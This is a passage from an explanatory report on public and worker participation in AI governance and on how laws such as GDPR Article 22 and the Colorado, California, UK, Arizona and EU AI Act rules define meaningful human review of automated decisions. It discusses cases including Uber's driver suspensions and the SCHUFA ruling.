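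Finally, an organisation may collect opinions without having to answer them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, a 2026 proposal for a participation ledger, observes that AI governance frameworks seldom provide a way to bind community input to system changes. The insurer could at least publish each suggestion with its own decision and reasons, so patients could see which ones it ignored. People also need to be able to object safely. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study in which students recommended rules for AI in a design class, notes that students have less power than teachers even in discussions meant to be open. It calls for early involvement, shared authority and safe conditions for dissent.

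### A grading algorithm and a camera policy

Ofqual consulted the public on England's 2020 exam grades for two weeks in April and received more than 12,000 responses, but the consultation did not reopen the main decision. The education secretary had already directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, so some kind of statistical adjustment was almost certain. Ofqual asked about the aims of the adjustment and reported broad support for most of its proposals. It did not publish the full method until results day.

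A pupil could easily have agreed in April that grades should mean the same from year to year, but might have objected on learning that this could deny them an A because of earlier pupils' results at their school. The Royal Statistical Society offered the help of two experts, but they declined to take part under a confidentiality agreement they feared would stop them from commenting publicly.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) held a consultation on face recognition before it had bought any such system. A draft policy on campus security cameras would have allowed the technology, and students objected. In February 2020 the university dropped the idea, saying that the concerns on campus far outweighed the limited benefits.

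UCLA could easily accept the students' objection because it had no contract to cancel and could keep its cameras without face recognition. Its administrators also kept the right to decide, so the students reached only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. A national campaign against face recognition on campuses was also under way, so the university may have been responding to the publicity as well as to its students' arguments.

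### What participants in AI projects could decide

Researchers and companies often describe their AI projects as participatory. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing" and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images to prove they are human is participating as work, usually without pay or any say in how the company uses the labels. Consultation is short and occasional, while participation as justice requires a lasting partnership. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common each kind is.

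In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. The papers they reviewed often left unclear how much power participants had.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects. All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on the model itself, such as its goals or its threshold for classifying cases. None let them rule out AI. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 consulted people just once.

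In the insurer's case, patients with a say over the interface could make the denial letter easier to read. They would need a say over the model to change how similar two bills must be before the software flags them as duplicates, and a say over the system's purpose to stop the insurer from automating denials at all.

The finding that nobody could rule out AI partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had rejected AI at the first meeting, the project probably would not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. But interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest that the constraint is real. They said organisations often let them discuss how to use AI but not whether to, and that they lacked time and money. One said "participatory" in practice meant two hours with participants, which was still better than nothing.

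In a newer survey, *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 projects and found participation in defining the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72, but in developing the model in only nine. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues criticised might not have qualified. The figures therefore don't show that practice has improved since 2023, although they look more encouraging.

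Patients tend to be involved in developing a tool but not in overseeing it once it is in use. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of digital tools for cancer care, only two of which explicitly used AI methods. Patients or carers took part in design and early development in 32 studies, in deployment in ten, and in governing or monitoring the tool afterwards in none. Yet many faults, like the confusion over knees, appear only once a system is handling real cases.

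Consultation can help even when the people consulted have little power. In a trial of ways to talk to surgical patients about AI, three advisers with experience as patients made the materials less technical and less promotional. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* states that public contributors had no authority over the trial's design or the outcomes it measured. This disclosure lets readers judge how much the advisers' involvement mattered.

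### What happens when representatives object

Workers have more formal rights here than patients or students do. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | People involved | When | Information and help | If they object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German works councils | A council that employees elect | Before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff | The employer's plans, and an expert at its expense | The employer must reach agreement or win a ruling from a conciliation committee |
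| EU Platform Work Directive | Representatives of platform workers | Before the platform introduces or substantially changes an automated system | Information on the system, and an expert, whom larger platforms pay for | The platform must reply with reasons but can go ahead |
| EU AI Act | Workers' representatives and affected workers, whom the employer only has to inform | Before the employer uses a high-risk system at work | Notice that the system will apply to them | This duty gives them no power to stop it |
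| US screenwriters' agreement of 2023 | Union negotiators | During contract talks, with regular meetings afterwards | Disclosure of AI-generated material given to a writer | They can strike during talks and bring a grievance later |

Germany's works councils have the strongest standing right. The Works Constitution Act gives them *co-determination* over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer can't introduce it alone. Courts apply this to software capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer can't dispute the need for one.

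German works councils' right to co-determination has gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, because the staff used private accounts whose data the employer could not see. Fewer than half of German employees have a works council at all. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) combined interviews and group discussions with a survey of 410 people about AI in German personnel departments. They found that co-determination helped shape how companies introduced AI, but that companies adopted it mainly to become more efficient. Councils may therefore have more influence over how companies introduce AI than over why they adopt it.

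The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Platforms must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to a new automated system or a substantial change to an existing one. The representatives can choose an expert to assist them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The directive builds on older EU consultation rules, which entitle representatives to a reasoned response to their opinion.

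The directive adds a stronger protection once the system is running: platforms must evaluate the effects of the system's decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may include changing or abandoning the system. Couriers' representatives who object to a new pay algorithm can get an answer from the platform, and they can force it to act if they show that the algorithm discriminates.

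However, only people with an employment relationship have the right to consultation before a platform introduces a system. Representatives of self-employed couriers get some rights over personal data and explanations, but no right to be consulted, so a platform that misclassifies its couriers as self-employed avoids consulting them. The directive therefore also requires countries to presume that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work. The European Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers is wrongly classed as self-employed, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

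Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft as of late November. The Commission can now take late governments to court, and the court can fine them.

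A country can meet the directive's deadline and still give platform workers little say. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported in July that Estonia's bill required platforms to explain their algorithms but left out the presumption of employment. The ride-hailing company Bolt welcomed the bill because its drivers would remain independent contractors. If the final law kept that form, many drivers would have no right to be consulted about the software that assigns their work. While the government was preparing the bill, the researcher Kaire Holts told ERR News in *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that platforms were lobbying hard and that workers' representatives seemed to be missing from the talks. Poland's draft, by contrast, exceeds the directive's minimum, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

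The AI Act's duty is much weaker. Employers must inform workers before using a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many systems used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people. An employer that tells workers the day before the system starts has informed them, but too late for them to influence much. Other laws may still require consultation. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, then moved to postpone them.

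Collective agreements can go further because union members can withhold their labor. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting agreement, studios could not require writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of AI. The agreement covered AI that might do writers' work rather than software that makes decisions about them, but a union could bargain over either. When nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026, their demands included limits on AI.

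*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) proposes that workplace agreements cover the whole life of a system. Workers would be told about its purpose and data before adoption, test it and challenge unrealistic targets while the employer introduces it, and later help monitor errors and workload. A right to challenge targets would have mattered to naviHealth's case managers. Patients would have needed a separate way to be heard, and they lack the leverage workers have through strikes.

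### Who the representatives speak for

Representatives may not speak for everyone a system affects. The US housing department studied its Model Cities programme in 1968 and found that the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the very poor wanted. In AI projects the organisers usually choose the participants themselves, as they did in 74 of the 80 that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

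Electing representatives solves only part of the problem. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software gives 80 of its 100 nurses better shifts and the other 20, mostly single parents, more nights. An elected council could approve the software by a large majority and still be representing its voters faithfully. A works council also answers to current employees, while hiring software mostly affects applicants who are never hired. An organisation could reserve seats for the people a system is likely to treat worst, but it would still need individual appeals for anyone the representatives overlooked.

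### Whether a veto blocks useful systems

Giving groups a veto means that some good systems will be rejected. Suppose five groups must each approve a new system, and each would accept a good one 90 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, all five will accept a good system 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so the organisation loses about two in five good systems. Arnstein, who favoured giving residents more power, said that the arguments about cost, inefficiency and opportunistic leaders were "not to be taken lightly".

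The German arrangement reduces this danger because the neutral chair can break a deadlock. A works council can delay a useful system and bargain over its terms, but it can't necessarily block the system permanently.

Some evidence also links involving workers to greater use of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analysed data on 28,007 European employees. Those whose jobs suited generative AI were more likely to use it if they had more influence over decisions about their work. This association may not be causal, since well-run companies may both listen to their staff and adopt new tools sooner. The measure also covers influence in general, so it can't show the effect of a formal veto.

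A veto can cover only part of a system. If patients could reject only automated denials, the insurer would keep the part of its software that pays valid claims within a day. It would have to pay people to review the suspected duplicates, and the patients' group could insist that those reviewers see the surgical notes.

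## How the law tells real involvement from token involvement

A patients' group might persuade the insurer to show its reviewers the surgical notes, but most patients have no such group and depend on the law. Several laws now protect people from decisions that software makes alone, or give them a right to human review. Each law has to define what counts as real human review, because an organisation can otherwise comply by paying someone to approve the software's decisions without considering them.

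### The incentive in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

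The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and its software denies the knee claim without the clerk. If the denial affects the patient seriously enough, the patient can demand that a human look at it. But if the clerk presses "approve" on the denial first, the insurer can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. The patient may then lose the right to a proper review because a clerk spent eight seconds on the claim, and would be worse off than if nobody had looked at it.

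EU regulators said in joint guidelines from 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The guidelines don't bind judges, so the courts had to settle how much a reviewer has to do.

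### The *SCHUFA* ruling

The EU's highest court first had to decide what to do when one company runs the software and a person at another formally makes the decision. A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency Schufa. The applicant asked Schufa to explain the score. Schufa described its methods in general terms but withheld the details, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

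In December 2023 the court ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from Schufa, because Schufa had decided nothing. The bank could not give a useful one either, because it didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score.

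Under the ruling, what determined a refusal matters more than who signed it. But the judges set no threshold for "strongly", and a high refusal rate doesn't show how much the score mattered. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer lending cases. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them on their income and debts alone, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 40, the score decided most of the cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to see how the staff decide without the score.

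### Uber's risk team

Uber's dispute with its drivers concerned a reviewer inside the company. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts, alleging fraud. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling. The drivers asked for the information that the GDPR entitles people to about solely automated decisions. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that when the case first came before the Amsterdam district court in 2021, Uber replied that an "Operational Risk team" had made the decisions. The court accepted this.

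The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber said that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case of possible fraud that the software flagged. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". In particular, they had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber warned and temporarily blocked a driver, the risk team then contacted the driver, and their conversation determined whether the block became permanent.

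It was enough that Uber, which held the records, could not show what the team in Kraków had done. The judges did not have to establish that the team had ignored the files. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is sensible, because a driver cannot find out how long someone in another country looked at a file.

Evidence other than a conversation with the driver can also show that a review was real. An investigator might study the trip records carefully and rightly conclude that a driver had cheated. But unless they ask the driver, they will miss anything the records leave out, such as a closed road that forced a detour.

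According to Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the decisions were solely automated because the review didn't count, so the drivers had a right to an explanation. The judges also rejected Uber's argument that it could withhold the information to protect trade secrets and stop drivers from evading its fraud checks. They found withholding it disproportionate, given how unexplained dismissals affect workers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused three of the four drivers' requests, but was not satisfied that it had wrongly refused the fourth.

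The court ordered Uber to give drivers the data behind its decisions so that they could check whether the data were accurate and Uber had used them lawfully. In October 2023 it found that Uber had not complied. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

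### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty on Uber, for decisions that it found no person had reviewed. The case began with a 2020 complaint to the French authority, the CNIL, by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

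In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. A Reuters report carried by CNA adds that the software could flag a driver for taking an unnecessary detour or for accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022.

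Uber disputes much of this. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed.

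The 126 figure covers one year and one of the two practices, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The fact that those suspensions were short is a better argument for a smaller fine, although even a short suspension stops a driver's income at once. The dispute over permanent deactivations may depend on the question the Amsterdam judges asked in 2023. If Uber maintains that people made those decisions, it will need evidence of what those people did.

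Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber over automated driver blocking is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, or 46 per cent of the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land cites an analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

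The fine makes it riskier to leave people out of such decisions, so more companies may add a reviewer. Whether drivers benefit depends on how strictly regulators examine the reviewer. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority said reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when a case warrants it. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for drivers and couriers by requiring that a human make any decision to suspend or close their accounts.

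Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that under the proposal an organisation could let software alone make a decision even if a human could have made the same one. This would give companies less reason to add a token reviewer, but it would also weaken people's protection against fully automated decisions.

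### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

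The Act wrote the regulators' view of token reviewers into law, but it also relaxed the restriction on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A UK lender may now let software refuse loans without any human involvement, as long as it doesn't use sensitive data such as health records, for which stricter conditions apply. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. To avoid these duties, a lender has to show that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. Openly automating refusals is now easier than under the EU's rule, so a lender has less to gain from a nominal reviewer.

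The term "meaningful" is still vague. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new rules. In its older guidance on AI, it expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for reviewers to form an independent view, one not simply shaped by the system's output. This is hard to achieve if reviewers see the output at all. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, many people who had first judged a case correctly abandoned their answer after seeing a wrong AI rating. A UK organisation that took the committee's standard seriously would probably have to record the reviewer's view before showing them the output, and have someone else settle any disagreement.

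### Colorado's definition, element by element

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, specifies what a reviewer must do. It replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for *meaningful human review* if an automated system materially influenced it. The table gives the bill's definition and applies it to the clerk who denied the knee claim.

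| What the definition requires | The claims clerk |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation designates the reviewer | Passes |
| The reviewer has authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Fails if only a manager can reverse a denial |
| The reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence | Fails: the clerk sees a code, not the surgical notes |
| The reviewer has training for the review | Depends on the insurer |
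| The reviewer does not default to the system's output | Fails |
| The reviewer can find out what the output is for, what its material limitations are and what kinds of data went into it | Fails |
| The reviewer can find out the principal factors behind the output | Fails: "duplicate" is a result, not a factor |

The reviewer doesn't need to see source code, the model's internal numbers or other trade secrets. The clerk loses little without them, because he or she could not use them anyway. The clerk would benefit far more from knowing that the software ignores which knee a charge is for, and the bill requires developers to tell their customers about a system's known limitations.

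Two of the elements leave room for argument. One is that the evidence has to be "available", a word the bill doesn't define. The insurer might claim that the surgical notes were unavailable because it had never asked the hospital for them. Unless regulators or courts reject that argument, an organisation could reduce the reviewer's duty by collecting less evidence.

It is also hard to tell whether a reviewer "defaults" to the output, because frequent agreement doesn't prove it. An investigator would have to measure how long the reviewer spends on each case, or check what they do with outputs known to be wrong.

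The definition covers information, competence and authority, which are most of the conditions for stopping a wrong decision, but it leaves out time and the penalties for disagreeing. A naviHealth case manager with full files, good training and formal authority might have satisfied it on paper, despite the company's targets for the length of patients' stays. Someone under that pressure is arguably bound to default to the output, but an investigator who looked only at the training records and the job description would not discover this.

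### A presumption that the output mattered

In Colorado, an organisation can't avoid the law simply by having a person make the final decision. Unlike Article 22, which depends on whether a person took part, Colorado's bill applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the bill therefore has no general exception for outputs that a human reviews.

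This leaves an employer free to claim that its recruiters saw the software's score but ignored it. The Colorado Department of Law addressed that claim in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). A draft appeared in August, and the department adopted a revised version on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The rules presume that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision.

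The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The rules list several kinds:

- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review, and expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

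In one example in the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

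A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the law, so employers still have an incentive to use a human reviewer to avoid the duties to notify and explain. The incentive is weaker than under Article 22 because the employer has to prove that the review was substantial. Some attempts will fail because the reviewer had too little time. If 300 people apply and a recruiter needs ten minutes to read each application properly, the work takes 50 hours. An employer that produced a shortlist the same afternoon could hardly claim that one recruiter had read them all.

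The last kind of evidence, that recruiters sometimes override the system, is the weakest, because an employer could produce it by telling them to pick a low-ranked candidate at random now and then. Recruiters who use an accurate system well are the most likely to have no overrides. The evidence would mean more if the employer also had to show why the recruiter disagreed with the system and whether the recruiter was right.

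An earlier version of the presumption, in the draft of 6 October, was narrower. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), it applied only when a decision-maker saw the output and the decision also matched it. Requiring a match made some sense, since a score that a manager rejected is less likely to have decided the matter. But a score can shape a decision that departs from it, as when a manager compromises between the score and the other evidence.

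The adopted rules also cover systems that reviewers never question because they see only what remains after filtering. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may count as a material influence if the employer uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information the decision-maker considers. An applicant the software kept off the shortlist could therefore be entitled to a review, even if no recruiter saw the application.

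While the presumption was still a draft, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that it should be no broader than the statute. The objection has some force, because the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, whereas the rules presume that it did if somebody looked at it. Yet the statute also expressly allows the attorney general to create presumptions. Only the employer knows what its recruiters did, so rejected applicants would almost never succeed if they had to prove that a score had swayed a manager.

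### Review deadlines and the cost of a review

An employer must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45. Staney also quotes a provision that AI "may not assist" in the review, so an employer cannot have a second program check the first.

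These deadlines may be too long for the decisions they cover. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 1 February and sends the explanation on 3 March. If the applicant asks for a review the same day, the answer may not come until 17 April, 75 days after the rejection, and someone else will probably have the job by then. The August draft would have required organisations to suspend the unfavourable decision during the review where possible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A suspension could help a tenant or a current employee, but an employer can't easily hold a vacancy open for everyone it rejected.

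Organisations must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review (2026), the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. An organisation that refuses a review on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence.

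The inclusion of harm to the person on that list matters a great deal. Suppose a review costs a lender $40, a tenth of its refusals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $1,000, a review is worth $70 on average to the applicant (0.1 × 0.7 × $1,000), leaving aside loans that the reviewer approves by mistake. A lender that looked only at its own budget might call the $40 expense unreasonable, but the review is worth its cost once the lender counts the applicant's loss. But if the lender refuses 10,000 people and all ask for a review, the bill comes to $400,000, and the lender may well plead that it lacks the staff.

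MultiState reports that the August draft would have reversed the default for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs by presuming that a review was reasonable. The draft also required reviewers to be independent when feasible, which is relevant to cases like that of Orion Newby, whose appeal went back to the officer who had found him responsible.

### Who can rely on Colorado's law

The patient with the knee claim probably could not use the right to review. The bill lists the handling of insurance claims as a covered decision, but it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. It also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all of its duties except in employment decisions, and HIPAA generally covers health insurers. Schools and universities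 covered by the federal student privacy law can use their existing complaint and correction procedures instead of creating new ones.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who gets a token review can't sue under it, although the bill doesn't change other rights, such as those under discrimination law. Until 2030 the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, but can skip this step if the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years.

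The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that date. Crenshaw asked for at least a year between publication of the final rules and the first duties, and complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. The Department of Law offered only a statement that the attorney general would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that the statement doesn't bind anyone. That should worry applicants as much as businesses, since neither group can tell how much enforcement to expect.

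The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court in Colorado, which may delay enforcement further. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, or until 17 December counting from 19 November, but it may decide not to file. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and they can't be published until the attorney general issues a formal opinion.

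### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they resemble Article 22 more than Colorado's law. They cover a system only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The person must know what the output means and how to use it, must analyse it alongside whatever else bears on the case, and must have the power to settle or alter the outcome in light of what they find.

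The insurer's clerk would fail all three conditions, but many reviewers who defer to software could pass them. The radiologists who followed wrong AI ratings of mammograms knew how to use a rating, had the image in front of them and were free to disagree. The only doubt is whether they "analysed" the image, and a business could easily argue that they did. California's test doesn't mention time and, unlike Colorado's, doesn't require that the reviewer not default to the output.

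The states' different starting points lead to different results for the hiring manager in Colorado's example. A manager who interviews every candidate and also sees their scores is involved in the decision under California's test, so California's rules don't cover the system. In Colorado, the law covers the same employer unless it can produce evidence of the interviews. Employers that operate in both states will presumably keep those records.

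When California's rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's. A business must tell people about the system before using it and explain how it would make the decision if they opted out. It generally has to offer either an opt-out with an alternative process or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some tools that assess how well people would perform in a job or course, provided the tools work and don't unlawfully discriminate. California's rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, whereas Colorado's law has no size limit and covers non-profits.

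### Arizona's medical directors

Arizona's legislators addressed the problem ProPublica described at Cigna, where doctors signed denials in bulk. Since July 2026, the state has required a health insurer's medical director to review each denial individually when the insurer rejects a claim or a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

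The rule applies before the denial takes effect, so a patient doesn't have to ask for the review or even know about it. That is better protection than Colorado's right offers here, since few people are likely to use that right, judging by how rarely patients appeal insurers' denials. But "solely" is as weak here as in Article 22. A doctor who glanced at the chart before accepting the software's recommendation could claim to have relied on both. The law also sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still claim, as Cigna did, that very quick reviews were individual.

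Arizona's rule probably would not have prevented the denial of the knee claim. The software denied it as a duplicate bill, and whether two bills are for the same operation doesn't seem to be a question of medical necessity. An insurer could have a doctor carefully review every medical denial and still leave the administrative ones to the clerk.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An organisation therefore generally can't avoid the requirement by adding a reviewer. A developer can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

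The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

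Dividing the duties this way makes sense because neither company can fulfill them all alone. The insurer can't add an explanation to software it bought, and the developer can't give the insurer's clerks more time. But each can blame the other when oversight fails. The developer can say it supplied an override button, and the insurer can say it trained the clerks to use the screen they had. The duty on automation bias is also much easier to meet formally than in practice, since a developer might just put a warning on the screen.

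The Act also requires that, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers missed 21 per cent of false matches at the strictest setting. If two reviewers each missed that share and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 4 per cent. But the same pair of similar faces will often fool both reviewers, so the benefit is probably smaller.

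For uses such as hiring and credit, the EU has moved to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The requirements side by side

All six regimes require the reviewer to have some authority or independence, and most require information. They are weakest on time. Only Colorado's rules mention how much time a reviewer had, and they treat it as evidence an employer can offer, not as a duty. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some cases take seconds and a clerk can leave a file open without reading it. But organisations usually have records of how long each case was on screen, and a regulator could ask for them. It also matters who has the burden of proof. The Uber drivers won in 2023 because the company had to show what its reviewers did. Otherwise, the drivers would have had to prove what happened in an office they had never seen.

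| Regime | Applies from | Information | Authority | Time | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | All relevant data, under regulators' guidelines | Power and competence to change the decision, under the same guidelines | Not specified | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
| UK test | February 2026 | Not specified in the Act | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Not specified | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
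| Arizona, health insurers | July 2026 | Not specified beyond individual review | Independent medical judgement | Not specified | Not specified |
| California | 1 January 2027 | The output and any other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | Not specified | Not specified in the test |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Primary evidence, the output's limitations and its principal factors | Power to approve, modify or override | Time "reasonably necessary", as evidence against the presumption; 45 days to finish a requested review | The organisation must rebut the presumption, justify any refusal to review and keep records for three years |
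| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, under the postponement | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output | Power to disregard, override or stop it | Not specified, though overseers must have "necessary support" | The organisation must keep the system's logs for at least six months |

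## Designing and testing a human role that works

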